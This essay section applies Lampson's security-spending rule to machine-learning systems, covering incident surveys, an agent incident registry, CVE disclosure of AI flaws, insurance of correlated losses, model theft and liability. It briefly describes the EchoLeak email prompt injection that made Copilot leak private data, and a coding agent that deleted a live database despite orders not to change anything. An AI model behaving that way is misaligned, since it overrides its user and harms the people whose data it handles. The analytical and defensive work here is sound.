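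Faster recovery also reduces the probability, since a weakness is worth less to an attacker who will soon lose his access. Suppose discovery costs $8,000 a unit, but raising the repair rate by one a day costs only $1,000. The company can cut the average repair time from two days to half a day for $1,500, which makes mμ equal to 1 and deters the attacker. If it had bought only discovery, its total cost would have been $9,750. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's own examples, where attacks were cheap, a defender who could buy either capability bought only faster repair, and his total cost was 38% lower than if he could have bought only discovery.

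The probability in Lampson's rule therefore depends partly on how much a company spends on security, so the company can't treat it as fixed when choosing a budget. The probability of a burglary also depends on security spending, which means this dependence is not unique to machine learning.

Majumdar and Chavan describe their numbers as illustrative, and they did not fit the model to data on real attacks. The game covers one weakness at a time and assumes that the attacker knows the defender's capabilities. It also assumes that losses build up steadily until the defender repairs the system, which is reasonable for an agent that someone misuses day after day. But if an attacker copies confidential records in the first hour, repairing the system a day sooner prevents very little of the loss.

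## Incidents, disclosure and insurance: can probability and loss be estimated?

A company that tried to replace the illustrative numbers in Majumdar and Chavan's model with real ones would struggle to find any. Lampson complained in 2004 that there was "no accurate data" on the cost of security failures. He explained that most victims kept quiet for fear of embarrassment. The security experts and antivirus vendors who talked to the press about public incidents had every incentive to exaggerate the damage. Both problems remain, and machine learning adds another, because the owner of a model often can't tell that anyone has attacked it.

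### What practitioners have seen

In *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations about attacks on their models. Of the 25 that answered the question, 22 said they lacked the tools to secure their models. Ten organisations said poisoning would hurt them most, and two said adversarial examples would. These answers measure what organisations feared rather than how often attacks happened.

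Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether they had ever known anyone to circumvent an AI system at work. Twenty-four said yes, but only five of them described a possible attack on a model. Six described data breaches, four described conventional attacks such as stealing computing power to mine cryptocurrency, and nine gave too little detail to classify.

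Even the five cases are doubtful. In one, job applicants were gaming a recruitment system. In another, workers who feared automation would replace them had sabotaged the training labels. In two others, self-driving vehicles misread images, and the people who reported the errors doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose.

Five out of 139 is 3.6%. If the respondents were a random sample, the true share would lie between about 1.5% and 8.1%, at 95% confidence. The survey set no time limit, but suppose the invented firm with $200,000 at stake uses this range as its yearly probability. A measure that halves the probability is then worth between $1,500 and $8,100 a year, so the firm can't tell from the survey whether to pay $5,000 for it.

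The sample wasn't random either, because the researchers recruited people through their own contacts and online communities. Some respondents were very concerned about an attack that the researchers had made up as a check, and others may have missed real attacks. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025) cites a study in which 24% of practitioners had heard of none of the common attacks it listed.

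Documented attacks on models were still fairly rare in 2026. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 23 experts, reports that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen passwords and tampering with suppliers' software, which are cheaper and more reliable. If that is why attacks on models are rare, their rarity is little evidence of how well models would resist a determined attacker, and they could become common as soon as they cost less than phishing.

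### Counting incidents

Incident databases avoid some of the problems of surveys because they require evidence for each event. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, collected 487 records of events involving AI agents and other autonomous systems, disclosed between 2022 and 2026. They separated events that harmed somebody from those that only showed harm was possible:

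| How the event became known | Records | Records with actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw reported to the vendor | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Actual harm occurred in 184 of the records (38%), but that percentage depends mainly on what people choose to publish. If researchers had published twice as many demonstrations with the same results, it would have fallen to about 33% without any change in what happened to users. A single prolific source can have a similar effect. Of the 336 records in which a generative system acted, 24% involved harm, but the figure is 31% without Johann Rehberger's blog, which also supplied ten of the eleven attacks in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*.

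Nearly half of the harmful events had no attacker. In July 2025, for instance, a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a company's live database after its user repeatedly told it not to change anything. Lampson's rule can cover accidents too, but a firm that counted them as attacks would overestimate what it could save by keeping attackers out.

The registry can't supply a probability because nobody knows how many agents were running or how many incidents stayed secret. Its 92 harmful attacks amount to about 20 a year. That is a yearly probability of 0.2% for each company if 10,000 companies were using such systems, or 0.002% if a million were. If only one attack in a hundred becomes public, the figures rise to 20% and 0.2%. Depending on these guesses, estimates from the same records range from 0.002% to 20%, a factor of 10,000.

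Information about losses is even thinner. Kumar and colleagues left financial losses out of their analysis because too few records included them.

Conventional security has some of these problems too. A long-running public database of data breaches is, by its own account, skewed by where the law requires disclosure. But disclosure laws at least force some victims to come forward. The European Union's AI Act will do the same for high-risk AI systems, although lawmakers have postponed most of the requirements for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The Act also requires companies to keep logs for at least six months, which Pustozerova and colleagues warn may be too short. An attacker who gradually corrupts an agent's memory may go unnoticed until the early logs are gone.

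### From a report to a patch

Software engineers have a shared procedure for handling individual flaws. In early 2020, for example, a flaw in Internet Explorer let attackers run their own code on other people's computers. Such a flaw normally goes through four steps:

1. *Report.* Whoever finds it tells the vendor privately, or tells a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which can contact several vendors at once.
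2. *Number.* An authorised organisation assigns it an identifier in the CVE catalogue, so that everyone can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) set out who may do this. The Internet Explorer flaw became CVE-2020-0674.
3. *Score.* Analysts rate its severity out of 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). This one scored 7.5.
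4. *Patch.* The vendor releases a corrected version. Customers compare their version number with the record to find out whether they need it.

A company can't use the score directly in Lampson's rule, because the score measures how serious a flaw is in general, while the probability and cost of an attack vary from company to company.

The CVE system is also overloaded. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports that the catalogue gained 48,171 flaws in 2025 and that one analyst expects it to gain about 70,000 in 2026. According to the CVE Foundation's *Improving CVE*, the American government database that adds scores and product details to the records ran into funding trouble in late 2023 and could no longer process every record.

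Even so, the procedure can work for products built on a language model. In 2025 researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send out a user's private data. The flaw, called EchoLeak, was assigned the identifier CVE-2025-32711. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) gives its severity score as 9.3 and notes that Microsoft patched it and reported no sign that attackers had used it. A vendor can often fix a flaw like this by changing the code around the model.

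### When the flaw is in the model

Patching the model itself is much harder. Siva Kumar and colleagues pointed out that nobody knew how to confirm that a repaired model performed as well as the old one without sharing its weaknesses. They also noted that a company reading about a new attack had no way to scan its own models for it. When users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post offensive messages in 2016, Microsoft took it offline, which a company can't easily do with a model inside a car.

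Engineers may also have trouble reproducing a flaw, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If a jailbreak works on 5% of attempts, a developer who tries it ten times has a 60% chance of never seeing it work. The developer would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once, and another 59 after the repair to check that the rate had fallen below 5%. The developer also needs to know which version of the model the reporter used, and whether on a website or inside another company's product. According to *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), most reporting forms collect only the model's name.

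Companies also disagree about which failures count as security flaws. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% mentioned AI in their disclosure policies. The companies most readily accepted flaws that resemble conventional break-ins. Model extraction was in scope 90% of the time, prompt injection 71%, jailbreaking 27% and hallucination 17%.

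One procedure could arguably cover both conventional and AI flaws, because a customer whose confidential records are stolen suffers the same harm whether the attacker used SQL injection or prompt injection. People in charge of the CVE catalogue seem to lean this way. The CVE Board's minutes describe a draft guide to when AI flaws should receive a CVE number, and its drafters emphasised that most problems arise in applications, not in models. NVIDIA, which makes AI hardware and software, argues that models usually should not receive CVE numbers, because the vulnerabilities are in the software that loads and uses them.

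This works for EchoLeak but not for a universal jailbreak. If a thousand applications use the same model, giving each its own record would hide the common cause. The definition of a vulnerability also requires a breach of secrecy, integrity or availability, so it doesn't clearly cover a chatbot that explains how to make a weapon but hasn't leaked its owner's secrets or damaged the owner's data.

Some weaknesses affect models from several developers at once, and people who find them have usually had to report them to each developer separately. Longpre's team compared 12 reporting systems, found that their forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and built a form that can send one report to several organisations. These reports can now reach CERT/CC, whose experts decide whether to contact the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security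 gap across AI platforms*.

AI developers have also joined the CVE Program, but to help catalogue flaws in conventional programs rather than jailbreaks of their own models. Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic received temporary authority to assign CVE numbers to flaws that their models discover in certain software.

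### What an insurer would charge

Insurers have to price probability and loss even when the data are poor. They can charge extra for uncertainty, limit how much they will pay, or refuse the business, and they have done some of each with AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, produced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. An insurer that adds them to a general liability policy doesn't have to estimate the risk.

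Some insurers sell policies specifically for AI. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London for losses caused by AI tools that perform worse than expected. An insurer can test a chatbot before selling the policy and later measure whether it has become less accurate. This makes poor performance easier to price than an attack nobody has invented yet, so such policies are only weak evidence that insurers can estimate the probabilities Lampson's rule requires.

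In 2025, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon gave one reason for the industry's caution. He said insurers could cope with a $400 million loss at one company, but not with an AI provider's mistake that caused thousands of losses at once.

His point is easy to check with arithmetic. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing $100,000 to an attack in any year. It expects to pay out $1 million a year, or $1,000 per customer. If the attacks are independent, claims will exceed $2 million in fewer than one year in 600, so $2 million in reserve is nearly always enough. Now suppose that all the companies use the same model, and that each year there is a 1% chance that a flaw in it causes every company to lose $100,000. The insurer then pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $100 million in the other. Its average payout is still $1 million a year, but it must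 hold $100 million in reserve. If holding reserves costs 5% a year, the insurer has to charge each customer $1,100 to cover independent attacks and $6,000 to cover the shared flaw.

A company buying its own protection has an expected loss of $1,000 a year in both cases, so its budget under Lampson's rule is the same. The rule leaves out the extra cost of losses that happen at the same time. Recovery may also cost more when a thousand companies need the same specialists in the same week.

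Shared flaws were already common in classical systems. Lampson observed that once or twice a year an email virus such as "I love you" infected a million or two machines. Unlike the owners of those machines, a company that hosts a model can repair every customer's copy at once. But covering customers of different AI companies may not protect an insurer from shared flaws, because some attacks work on all their models. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that failures can spread from one organisation to the next as more of them depend on AI.

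### When there is no recovery

Lampson measured a loss by the cost of recovering from it, but some losses can't be undone. If someone steals a model's parameters, the developer still has its own copy, so it has nothing to restore, but it can't erase the thief's copy.

A developer can instead use the cost of living with the loss. Suppose a model will earn $20 million before it becomes obsolete, and a stolen copy would let a competitor take 30% of that. The theft would cost the developer $6 million, so a 1% yearly chance of theft is an expected loss of $60,000 a year. The same calculation applies to a stolen customer list.

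The cost of what the thief might do with the model is harder to estimate. He would face as few obstacles as someone who has downloaded an open-weight model. *AI Security Priorities* lists model theft among the incidents for which companies lack clear ways to detect the attack, identify the attacker or repair the damage. A developer who doesn't know about the theft can't warn the people it may harm.

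### Rare disasters

Records of past incidents are least useful when most of the risk comes from rare events. Suppose 99 incidents in 100 cost $10,000 each and the other costs $10 million. The average is $109,900, and the rare disaster accounts for 91% of it. Someone who studied 50 past incidents would have about a 60% chance of finding no disaster among them. They would then estimate the average at $10,000, about one-eleventh of the true average.

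A clean record doesn't give a precise probability either. If 500 companies have each used a new kind of agent for a year without a disaster, the yearly probability for each company could still be as high as 0.6%, at 95% confidence, even if their risks are independent. For a disaster costing $1 billion, each company's expected loss could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to $6 million a year. Lampson's rule is still meaningful here, but the record leaves too wide a range to set a budget.

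Operators of classical systems faced rare disasters too, and Lampson expected security to improve slowly unless there was a catastrophe. He made an exception for national security, where the stakes are higher and courts can't punish the attackers. Both conditions could hold for a jailbreak that helps a foreign group make a biological weapon. They could also hold for attacks by AI agents like those that broke into Hugging Face, since no court can punish the agents.

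The exception changes how a defender should decide, but the defender still has to economise. A government could set a maximum acceptable probability of disaster and look for the cheapest safeguards that keep the probability below it. It would still have to estimate that probability from tests, expert judgement and near misses, because measuring it directly would mean waiting for the disasters it is trying to prevent.

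### Who pays

A company can't lose more than it owns. If a developer with $50 million in assets has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a $1 billion disaster, its own expected loss is at most $50,000 a year, while the total expected loss to everyone is $1 million a year. As with leaks of training data, a developer that considered only its own losses would buy too little protection.

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, had identified the same problem in ordinary computing in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001). He compared how banks in different countries handled disputed cash machine withdrawals. In the United States, a bank had to refund the customer unless it could prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there became careless and suffered more fraud than American banks,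 which used much the same machines and spent less on security but had a reason to spend the money well.

A bank's customer can change banks, but the victim of a jailbreak usually has no choice of developer. Lawmakers can correct this, as American rules did for cash machines, by making developers pay for harm they could have prevented cheaply. Liability would also give developers a reason to buy insurance, and insurers a reason to demand better safeguards. But a victim has to show which model helped the attacker to make its developer pay, and there may be no record of that if the attacker ran an open-weight model on their own computer.
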